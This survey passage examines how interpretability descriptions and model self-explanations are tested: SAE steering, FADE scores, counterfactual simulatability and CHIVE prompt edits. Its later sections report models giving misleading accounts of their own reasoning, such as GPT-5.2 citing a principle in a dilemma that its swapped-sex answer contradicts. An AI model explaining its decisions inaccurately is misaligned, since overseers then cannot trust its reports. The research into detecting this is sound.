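The tests so far measure which inputs activate a unit. A description can pass all of them without showing how the unit affects the model's output. For example, Liu and colleagues found an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on "progress" and related words. When they amplified it, British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry" became more likely. "Words about progress" correctly describes what activates the feature, but amplifying the feature would not make the model write about progress.

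A unit *encodes* a concept if its activation indicates whether the concept is present in the input. The model *uses* that information only if changing the activation changes the model's output. Later layers might not depend on the unit. To test for use, a tester has to intervene by setting the activation to a chosen value while the model runs.

### How often the two differ

Liu and colleagues compared what activates a feature with how it affects the output, using 215 features for which they had reliable descriptions of both. The two descriptions had the same core meaning for 29.3% of the features. For example, one feature responds to construction materials and promotes words like "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the meanings were different but related, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". The descriptions of the remaining 15 features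 (7%) had no clear connection.

What activates a feature differed from what it promotes for 70.7% of features, but this figure exaggerates the practical problem. Someone told that a feature responds to tourism could probably guess that it promotes the names of destinations, but it would be harder to guess that a feature for "alone" promotes "horrible" and "disgusting". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 features by hand and found no clear relation between the two for 13%. Both studies included only features with good descriptions of both, so neither figure applies to features in general.

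Some features make sense only in terms of what the model outputs. A feature might activate whenever the model is about to write a certain word, so the excerpts that activate it may seem to have nothing in common. The LessWrong forum post *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes an evaluation of 50 features and attributes seven failed explanations to features of this kind.

### Swapping in a value from another input

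Huang and colleagues illustrate their intervention test with the prompt "The year after Y is". Suppose a neuron's explanation is "years". The tester runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, then runs "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation substituted in. If the neuron carries the year and the model uses it, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, the model got the year from somewhere else. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes as predicted.

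The experiments used similar tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs in the past tense and naming capitals. For each task, the team checked that GPT-2 XL could complete at least 30 prompts correctly, then formed 256 random pairs. They mostly swapped groups of neurons, because a concept may be spread over many of them. They ranked neurons in three ways and swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on up to 100%:

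- by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept
- by measured activation, which had to be high on words for the concept and low on the other words in the prompts
- at random

Neurons chosen by measured activation had by far the largest effect. On most tasks, those chosen using GPT-4's explanations had about the same effect as random ones. Neurons chosen using explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than those chosen by measured activation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by measured activation accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still about 1,280 neurons, and the team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

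A neuron can match its explanation and still fail the test. A neuron for "years" might have the same activation for 2000 and 2023, so swapping that activation would change nothing, even if the model used the neuron to recognise that the prompt contains a year. But this can't be the main reason for the poor result, because the ranking by measured activation also selected neurons only for responding to the concept in general, and swapping their activations did change the answers.

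More likely, many of the neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations hardly responded to the concept in these prompts. That would fit the low precision Huang and colleagues found on generated sentences. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4's explanations are a poor guide to which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that neurons often encode concepts the model does not use.

### Recognising a feature's effect in text

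Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a description against text that the model writes while they manipulate the feature, which is known as steering. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", for up to 25 tokens each. It does this at four settings of the feature, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 short texts. The team chose settings that change the model's next-word probabilities by a fixed amount, so that the steering is similarly strong for every feature.

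They then do the same with two randomly chosen features. GPT-4o mini judges which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. One feature's description was "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". The model wrote about an opioid epidemic, a migration crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn at the positive settings, but its texts at the negative settings had nothing to do with emergencies.

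The team compared feature descriptions from three sources. The first is the usual set of excerpts that activate the feature. The second, vocabulary projection, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final state into word scores, and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The third, token change, amplifies the feature on random text and lists the words whose scores change most.

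The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. The input test uses five activating and five neutral sentences. Residual features come from the running state that every layer adds to, and MLP features come from the MLP in each layer.

| Source of the description | Residual, input test | Residual, output test | MLP, input test | MLP, output test |
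|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating excerpts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 35.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 22.3 | 40.3 |
| All three, one description from the combined data | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| All three, separate descriptions joined together | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 |

Descriptions from activating excerpts did better on the input test, and the other two kinds did better on the output test. For residual features in GPT-2 small, however, all three kinds passed the output test between 42.8% and 44.1% of the time, which is a tie given the margins of error. Descriptions that combined all three sources did better on both tests than those from any one source.

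The output scores overstate how often the judge recognised the right set, because a guess succeeds a third of the time. If the judge recognises the right set for a share k of features and guesses for the rest, the pass rate is k + (1 − k)/3. Under this assumption, a pass rate of 66.9% means that the judge recognised about half of the features, and 49.2% means about a quarter. For MLP features, descriptions from activating excerpts passed the output test 35.1% of the time, barely more than the one third expected from guessing, although half of them passed the input test.

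The alternatives are also easy to rule out, because they are two random features. *SAEExplainer*, which reuses this test, compares it to a multiple-choice reading task. The description "crises" would probably do as well as "epidemics and invasions", so a pass doesn't show that a description is precise. A failure may mean that the description is wrong or that the feature has no recognisable effect on these prompts.

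Descriptions of a feature's output can also help generate inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this on 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B for which Neuronpedia had no activating text. For each feature, they used the two output-based methods to make 150 sentences and 1,450 random combinations of the listed words. For 62% of the residual features and 9.1% of the MLP features, at least one of these inputs activated the feature. Some of these successes may be luck, since each feature had up to 1,600 attempts. A comparison with randomly chosen words would show how much the descriptions helped.

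### FADE's Faithfulness score

Faithfulness, the fourth score in Puri and colleagues' framework, measures how much more often a concept appears in the model's text when a tester changes the feature. The model continues 50 random natural texts for 30 tokens each, at seven settings of the feature from −50 to 50. For a neuron, the setting multiplies its ordinary activation. For an SAE feature, it multiplies the highest activation found in natural text. A judge model then rates whether each continuation expresses the concept. If R₀ is the share that do when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share at any setting, then:

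Faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

A negative result counts as 0. This table gives invented counts, out of 50 continuations, for a feature that promotes its concept and one that suppresses it.

| Setting | −50 | −10 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the concept | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Suppresses the concept | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the first feature, R₀ is 0.04 and R is 0.28, so Faithfulness is 0.24/0.96, or 0.25. For the second, R is also 0.04 and Faithfulness is 0, the same as for a feature with no effect. Giving a suppressing feature a negative setting may sometimes promote the concept, but the score cannot detect a decrease. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that suppression is hard to measure when a concept is already rare. In the example, the count can only fall from 2 to 0. Starting from texts about the concept would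 leave more room for a decrease.

SAE features averaged about 0.15 to 0.17, while neurons in four layers of Gemma-2-2B averaged between 0.009 and 0.025. Scores as low as the neurons' could come from chance alone, because the formula compares the best of six non-zero settings with the zero setting. If a concept has a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in each continuation, whatever the setting, and the counts vary independently, the average score will still be about 0.015.

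The gap between neurons and SAE features is hard to interpret because the interventions differ in size. Fifty times a feature's highest recorded activation is a very large change, but fifty times a neuron's ordinary activation may be small if the neuron is nearly inactive on that text.

The choice of description also matters. In a comparison on SAE features, descriptions made from the top ten words of a vocabulary projection scored 0.29 on Faithfulness, while the team's descriptions from activating excerpts scored 0.21. On Clarity, which uses generated inputs, the vocabulary projection descriptions scored lower, at 0.38 against 0.57.

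### The model's own text as evidence

In an input test, a generator writes the inputs and the result is the unit's activation. In the tests by Gur-Arieh and Puri, the starting text is unrelated to the description, and the result is text written by the model under study. Since no generator has to express the description, misread prompts and a preference for typical examples cannot distort the inputs. The three sets in the multiple-choice test also come from the same model and prompts, so their style doesn't give away the answer.

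An activation is a number that can be read directly, but output text has to be interpreted, so a judge model becomes the oracle and its mistakes become errors in the score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared their judge with three graduate students on 100 features, and the judge did better than the students. However, GPT-4o mini both wrote the descriptions and judged them, so it may have recognised its own phrasing. The judge is also instructed to look for literal words from the description, which favours descriptions that happen to contain the right word.

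The intervention can also put the model in a state it would rarely reach on its own. The multiple-choice test sets the feature to the same value on every token, even where it would normally be inactive. When the team tried stronger settings on a feature about purchasing, one text consisted almost entirely of the word "purchase". A judge would easily match that text to its description, although it reveals little about what the feature does in ordinary use. Puri and colleagues do not check whether the continuations make sense, so such a text could count in full towards Faithfulness.

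A feature's effect may also depend on the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary between prompts and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Three short openings such as "I think" cover very little of that variation.

Liu and colleagues avoid some of these problems by amplifying a feature in texts that already activate it. They record how much each possible next word gains or loses, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The judge only decides which words fit the description. The score is the share of the total gain that the description covers, minus a penalty for words it wrongly presents as promoted. Suppose "cute" gains 3, "lovely" gains 2 and "fierce" loses 1. "Affectionate words" covers the whole gain and scores 1, while a broader description that also includes "fierce" scores 1 − 1/5,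 or 0.8.

When a second model judged the same evidence, it agreed with the first on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions. On this score, Liu and colleagues' agent averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for token change. But the agent had up to ten rounds to revise its descriptions using the same score, and token change had none, so some of the agent's lead may come from fitting the test.

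## Questions generated to check a model's account of its own answer

Generated inputs can also test a model's explanation of a whole answer. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user asks a model whether dolphins swim, and it answers "yes", explaining that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect the model to say "yes" when asked whether starfish swim. If it says "no", the explanation was misleading, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

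A tester can check a model's explanation of its own answer by having a second model write related questions. An observer, either a person or another model, uses the explanation to predict how the first model will answer them. The tester then puts the questions to the first model and compares its answers with the predictions. An explanation that leads to correct predictions has high counterfactual simulatability. The tester does not need to know the true answers to the questions, because the test compares the predictions only with what the first model answers.

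### Generality and precision

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced two scores for this test. Both exclude unsimulatable questions, those for which the explanation implies no answer. For example, the explanation "All aquatic animals swim" implies an answer about starfish but none about camels, which are not aquatic, so an observer who predicts "no" for camels is guessing.

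Precision is the share of simulatable questions for which the observer's prediction matches the model's answer. If a generator writes ten questions, four are unsimulatable and the model answers five of the other six as predicted, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Generality measures how varied the simulatable questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between two simulatable questions

"All aquatic animals swim" is more general than "all dolphins swim", because it also covers questions about starfish and sea snakes. But generality, unlike recall, does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the explanation leaves out.

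Observers have to fill gaps with their own knowledge, such as the fact that starfish are aquatic. If the model does not class starfish as aquatic, its answer of "no" can be consistent with its explanation and still lower the explanation's precision. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking the model's knowledge for every question would take too long.

### Results from 2023

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, on two tasks. The models answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require several facts, and they chose the more helpful of two replies to a post. They explained their answers either with a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer, or with a post-hoc explanation, which is written after it.

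GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but it also said it is not hard to find pork belly there. On StrategyQA, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the reply task, it was 85% to 93%. Neither kind of explanation was clearly better. Making a model defend the answer it had not chosen lowered precision from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a very bad explanation.

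Three crowd workers judged each StrategyQA question. Their agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.50. GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.49, and GPT-3.5's was 0.34. On the reply task, people's agreement with one another was only 0.27 and GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.30, so the team used GPT-4 as the observer for that task. Because people agreed so little with one another, GPT-4's agreement with them is weak evidence that it was a suitable observer.

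People also rated how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 to 0.02), although raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at nearly 0.4. Convincing explanations were therefore no better for predicting the model's answers. Each precision score came from only about six simulatable questions, which would weaken any real correlation but probably did not hide a strong one.

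### Answers in free text

Nobody can predict a news summary word for word, so Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into small pieces of information, such as "include the key event" and "include quotes". A new article is simulatable if it contains everything the explanation mentions. Precision is the share of the explanation's pieces that appear in the model's summary of the new article.

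Human annotators gave GPT-4 Turbo's explanations a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice. The generator also did worse on the medical task, where people judged 52 of 90 generated questions simulatable, compared with 74 of 76 generated news articles. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations correctly, but 57% of the medical ones.

As a check, the team put the original explanation into the prompt for each new output, and precision rose to 1.00. Low precision on the medical task therefore does not show that matching the explanations was impossible. The low precision may still reflect sensible behaviour. For example, if someone with chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, the advice should change, even though every detail in the first explanation still applies.

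The high score for summaries is also less impressive than it looks, because almost any good summary includes the key event, whether or not an explanation mentions it. The prompt also told the model to keep these explanations abstract, which helps them apply to many articles.

### Measuring the improvement

The same problem affects yes-or-no questions. If a model has said that dolphins swim, most observers will predict "yes" for sharks without reading the explanation. A two-phase design corrects for this by having the observer predict the new answer twice, first from the original question and answer alone, then with the explanation added. The explanation's score is the gain in accuracy. This design does not depend on a hint changing the model's answer, unlike tests that plant one in the prompt and check whether the explanation mentions it.

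Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, so the explanations removed about 35% of the observers' errors.

This invented example shows what happens when a generator adds 50 questions that everyone predicts correctly even without the explanation.

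| Questions | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harder questions | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| The same 50 plus 50 easy ones | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Easy questions raise precision (accuracy with the explanation) from 0.80 to 0.90, but they halve the plain gain and leave the normalised gain unchanged. Plain gains are therefore not comparable across question sets of different difficulty.

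### Why the 2026 results differ

Three studies from 2026 used the two-phase design. In January, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) returned to StrategyQA with seven sets of follow-up questions. Models wrote three of the sets. The other four contained edited versions of the original question, with changes such as replacing "a car" with "a sports car" or "all birds" with "some birds", adding background facts, or overturning an assumption.

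In February, Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model might predict whether a patient has heart disease, and an observer would then predict the model's answer for another patient who differed in at most two features.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used 1,204 pairs of questions that people had written about the same passage. It compared models' own explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the passage that most influenced an answer. The table shows the gains from models' own explanations.

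| Study | Observer | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, January | Weaker model | 30 to 32 |
| | Stronger model | 15 to 16 |
| | 28 people | 2 |
| Mayne and colleagues, February | Five models, averaged | 4 to 11 |
| Hong and Roth, June | GPT-5 mini, chain of thought | 18 to 24 |
| | GPT-5 mini, post-hoc explanation | 3 to 4 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the observers, because weaker observers have more to learn from an explanation. In the February study, the two strongest observers gained about 5 points and the other three gained 11 or 12. After normalising, the gains are about 23% for the two strongest and 33% to 36% for the others, so the difference is smaller but remains.

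Explanations also made observers less likely to predict a change when the model's answer had stayed the same. Observers made this mistake 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. A simple reminder that small changes often don't affect the answer might have achieved some of this reduction, but the study did not test one.

The large gains in January may instead come from model observers guessing more often after they saw an explanation. The observers could decline to guess, and the study seems to have counted this as an error. This could explain why, on questions with added background facts, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time before it saw an explanation, which is worse than chance. If an observer declines 40% of the questions, then reads an uninformative explanation and guesses at random on those, its accuracy rises by 20 points on average,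 although it has learned nothing about the model.

People had to guess every time, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people as well as models, but the clearest effect on people was greater confidence. The model observer's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so its gains are poor evidence of what people would gain.

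### Information that any explanation would give

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answer without revealing how the model reached it. In the June study, the published prompt for the observer leaves out the passage, so an explanation that quotes the passage gives the observer facts it lacked. One question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the observer predicted "1890". With the chain of thought, which included the mismatch, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

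The results for feature attributions fit this account. Quoting the most influential sentence raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word made almost no difference. When another model rewrote the evidence as a fluent explanation, the gain was only about 2 points. Even a randomly chosen sentence added about 4 points for Llama 3, compared with 17 for the most influential one. But the missing passage cannot explain everything, because post-hoc explanations also drew on the passage and helped much less than chains of thought.

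The clearest evidence comes from swapping explanations between models. In the June study, Llama 3's chain of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points. In the February study, observers saw every detail of each case, so explanations did not have to supply missing facts. The team replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%, depending on the model family.

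The remaining advantage was 1.7 to 4.3 points and was statistically significant for every model family. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a different model that was given only the question and had produced the same answer could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Averages also hide misleading explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a self-driving car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It said it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but when the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The team calls these explanations highly misleading, although its count may include cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

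A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations should allow for this instead of treating a single run as definitive. Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured the effect for two models by calculating the score of an observer who always predicts the model's most common answer. This observer's normalised gain would be 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual gains were about 35%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

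### Which questions the generator writes

Chen and colleagues told the generator to write questions whose answers it could "confidently guess" from the explanation. People judged only 53% to 59% of the resulting StrategyQA questions to be simulatable. The figure was 56% for Polyjuice, an older tool that edits the original question without using the explanation. Using the explanation therefore hardly increased the share of simulatable questions, but it made the questions much more varied.

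Leaving out questions whose answers don't follow from the explanation makes precision easier to interpret, but it also hides how vague an explanation is. If an explanation predicts answers to only two of ten questions and the model answers both as predicted, precision is 1. A tester should therefore also report the share of questions for which the explanation predicts an answer. Asking for confident guesses may also favour typical cases, such as sharks, over cases like starfish that might expose the mistake.

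Which questions count as easy may differ between the generator and a person. In the January study, people without explanations correctly predicted the model's answers on 46–58% of the model-written questions, compared with 76–82% for three of the four edited sets. Explanations raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points on the edited sets but made almost no difference on the model-written questions. Accuracy on the model-written questions had plenty of room to improve, so the lack of a gain cannot be explained by those questions being too easy.

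Unsimulatable questions explain only part of the low accuracy. If people answered about 80% of simulatable questions correctly and guessed on the unsimulatable ones, as the 2023 figures suggest, they would be right about 68% of the time overall. With explanations, participants in the January study answered only 47% to 58% of the model-written questions correctly. The crowd workers in the 2023 study had passed a qualification test, which may have made them more accurate.

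Mayne and colleagues avoid model-written questions in their main test because these can differ too much from the original question or describe impossible cases. When they used an earlier method to generate counterfactuals from breast cancer records, one described a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They take their own question pairs from existing datasets, although the employee data are synthetic and a program generated the moral dilemmas.

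The team also tried model-written variants of questions about social stereotypes. The normalised gains were 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, far below the 35% in the main test. The change of topic may explain the drop, rather than the use of a model to write the variants. The moral dilemmas, which no language model wrote, also had an average gain of only 6%. Testing model-written variants and variants not written by a model on the same original questions would separate the two causes.

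### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

A user can also ask the model itself what would have changed its answer. An early study of such checks, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on problems small enough to check completely. In one problem, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. The researchers ran each model on all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where its prediction changed. They then asked the model to edit an input so that its own prediction would change.

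On the income data, 97% of the edits worked on average, but many edits across the three datasets were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to edit a cheaper house so that it would value the house above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Such an edit reveals almost nothing about which houses o3 values that highly. When the team asked for the smallest edit that would work, the success rate on the income data fell to 36%. Across all datasets, the models found the smallest working edit only 15% of the time.

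The team reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the model's failed edits failed with every wording, so unstable answers were not the main cause of the failures. The team also examined 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no attempt by the model to predict its own behaviour. Telling it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

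A model asked to write its own test cases is therefore likely to produce edits that either are too large to be informative or do not change its answer. Newer models may do better, but a tester can instead run the model on many small variations of an input and see which ones change its answer.

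## Prompt edits whose outcomes are measured

A tester who wants to know what caused a model's answer can edit the prompt, run the model again and compare the results. The model's new answers serve as the labels, so nobody has to assume them from a prompt. But someone still has to choose which edits to make, because a long prompt allows too many to try them all.

### Hints planted in the prompt

Researchers can add a possible cause to a prompt, then remove it and see whether the model's answer changes. For example, they might add the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. If the model answers B with the hint and A without it, the hint affected its answer, and a good explanation should mention it. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) used three such settings: a suggested exam answer, a moral dispute told in the first or third person,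 and a role the user claims when making a request the model might refuse.

Such tests are easy to run and have clear answers, but each covers only one known cause and one known effect. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models to write reasoning from which a second model could predict their answers to changed questions. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites the outcome as a warning, because scores rose by 35 points with planted hints but by only 2 on general benchmark questions.

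Part of this gap comes from the choice of measure. The 2 points are a gain in accuracy, while the 35 are a gain in the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

Suppose hints change 20% of answers, and the second model correctly identifies 95% of the unaffected answers both before and after training. If training raises the share of changed answers it detects from 20% to 80%, the G-mean rises from 0.44 to 0.87, but accuracy rises only from 0.80 to 0.92.

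The warning still holds, because on two of the four main datasets even the small gain on general questions came from changes in the models' answers rather than better reasoning. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of question, and they call their hints somewhat artificial.

### The four steps of CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to look for causes of model behaviour that nobody planted. A language model proposes causes and edits prompts to test them. Each edit is then judged by whether it changes the responses of the model under study, called the target.

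CHIVE starts by sampling 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. In one prompt, a user asks for an explanation of a 50-line animation script. Its function randomNum(max, min) multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". Despite the names, randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The target model, Gemma-3-27B, wrongly said the range ended at or near "max" in 26 of 30 responses.

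In the screening step, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour is. CHIVE continues if the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of responses. The screening model also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation.

An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answers the fixed question for every response. The table shows most of the experiments on randomNum.

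| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added on what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to find bugs added | 43% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

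Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 responses to 1. The meaningful names "multiplier" and "offset" worked nearly as well, which suggests that the improvement did not come from Gemma being more careful with meaningless names. The agent concluded that names suggesting the ends of a range cause the error.

In the last step, a judge model scores, from 1 to 10, how well the experiments support the explanation. For evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues average five of these scores and keep only investigations with a mean of at least 8.

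### What 30 responses can show

Each investigation supplies up to four claims for later tests, two true and two false. An edit counts as a cause if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not a cause if it changed the rate by at most 15. Edits in between are left out. For example, renaming the parameters "a" and "b" changed the rate by 83 points, so it counts as a cause.

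Both rates come from samples. If they are p₁ before the edit and p₂ after it, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30)

When both rates are near 50%, the standard error of their difference is 12.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±25 points. The real uncertainty is slightly larger. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that 95% intervals of this type for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 data points.

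With 30 responses per prompt, "at most 15 points" means a difference of no more than four responses, and "at least 50 points" means a difference of 15 or more. This table shows how often an edit of a given true strength would get each label, assuming the two true rates are equally far above and below 50%.

| True change, in points | Counts as no cause | Left out | Counts as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
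| 0 | 75% | 25% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 63% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 34% | 64% | 1% |
| 30 | 11% | 82% | 7% |
| 40 | 2% | 74% | 24% |

With the 15-point limit, an edit that has no effect will almost never count as a cause, but an edit that changes the error rate by 20 points will be missed about a third of the time. The comment explaining the parameters lowered the error rate by 13 points, from 26 responses to 22, so it would not count as a cause. The 95% interval for that change runs from a 33-point decrease to a 7-point increase.

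Some important effects are smaller still. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) also had a language model propose causes and write the edits, but they tested each cause on hundreds or thousands of inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an otherwise identical application mentioned a minority religion. A tester would need about 1,400 responses to each version of a single prompt to reduce the margin of error to 3.7 points. Testing one prompt repeatedly and averaging over many inputs measure different things, though, because a small average over 2,500 applications can come from a few in which the mention changed the decision.

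Karvonen and colleagues train on noisier data, because it comes from only 10 responses per prompt. With the same limits, an edit with no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time would count as a cause about 4% of the time. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reuses the CHIVE procedure, avoids a sharp limit by training a model to estimate how often the behaviour will occur after the edit.

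### Why the written explanations are not labels

Each investigation also produces a written explanation, but Karvonen and colleagues do not use it as ground truth. They expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or to omit important causes.

The randomNum report lists as refuted the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug in order to stay helpful. But asking Gemma to find bugs cut the number of responses with the error from 26 to 13. This result does not refute the idea, though the idea could still be wrong, because the request may have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully.

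According to the report, Gemma also gave the correct range about 97% of the time after the parameters were renamed "a" and "b". The fixed question cannot establish this, because a response that gives no range also counts as free of the error. The question also mentions "max", which no longer appears in the edited code. So although the outcome of an edit is measured, a model still has to read the responses, and its errors can affect the rate.

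Karvonen and colleagues tried having a model judge whether explanations were correct, and found this unreliable. Explanations often named something close to the tested cause without matching it, and longer ones could score well by including more guesses.

### No gain from tools that read activations

The first use of the data was to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

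- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes the activations at a chosen token in free text
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the most active features at a token with their descriptions

The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The AUC here is the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one.

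| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also did not help when the target was Qwen3-8B or when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and tokens.

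The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The natural-language autoencoder did so for 3 of the 479 true claims examined. Its output made Opus predict no effect more often, which lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%.

In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would have no effect. The change did have an effect, and the predictor had leaned towards the right answer when it saw only the transcript.

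The result for sparse autoencoders also depends on the feature descriptions, which came from Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's default descriptions did poorly in the *SAEExplainer* tests on other models, so better descriptions might improve the result, though they would still describe only what activates a feature.

### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some from a different source of prompts, and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 when it was given the same transcripts.

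The models also improved on planted hints, which the training data did not target. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's stated opinion would change its verdict on a moral dispute. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it did not. The larger model never predicted a change before training and did so in only 11% of the cases with a real change afterwards, though it got better at ranking those cases above the others.

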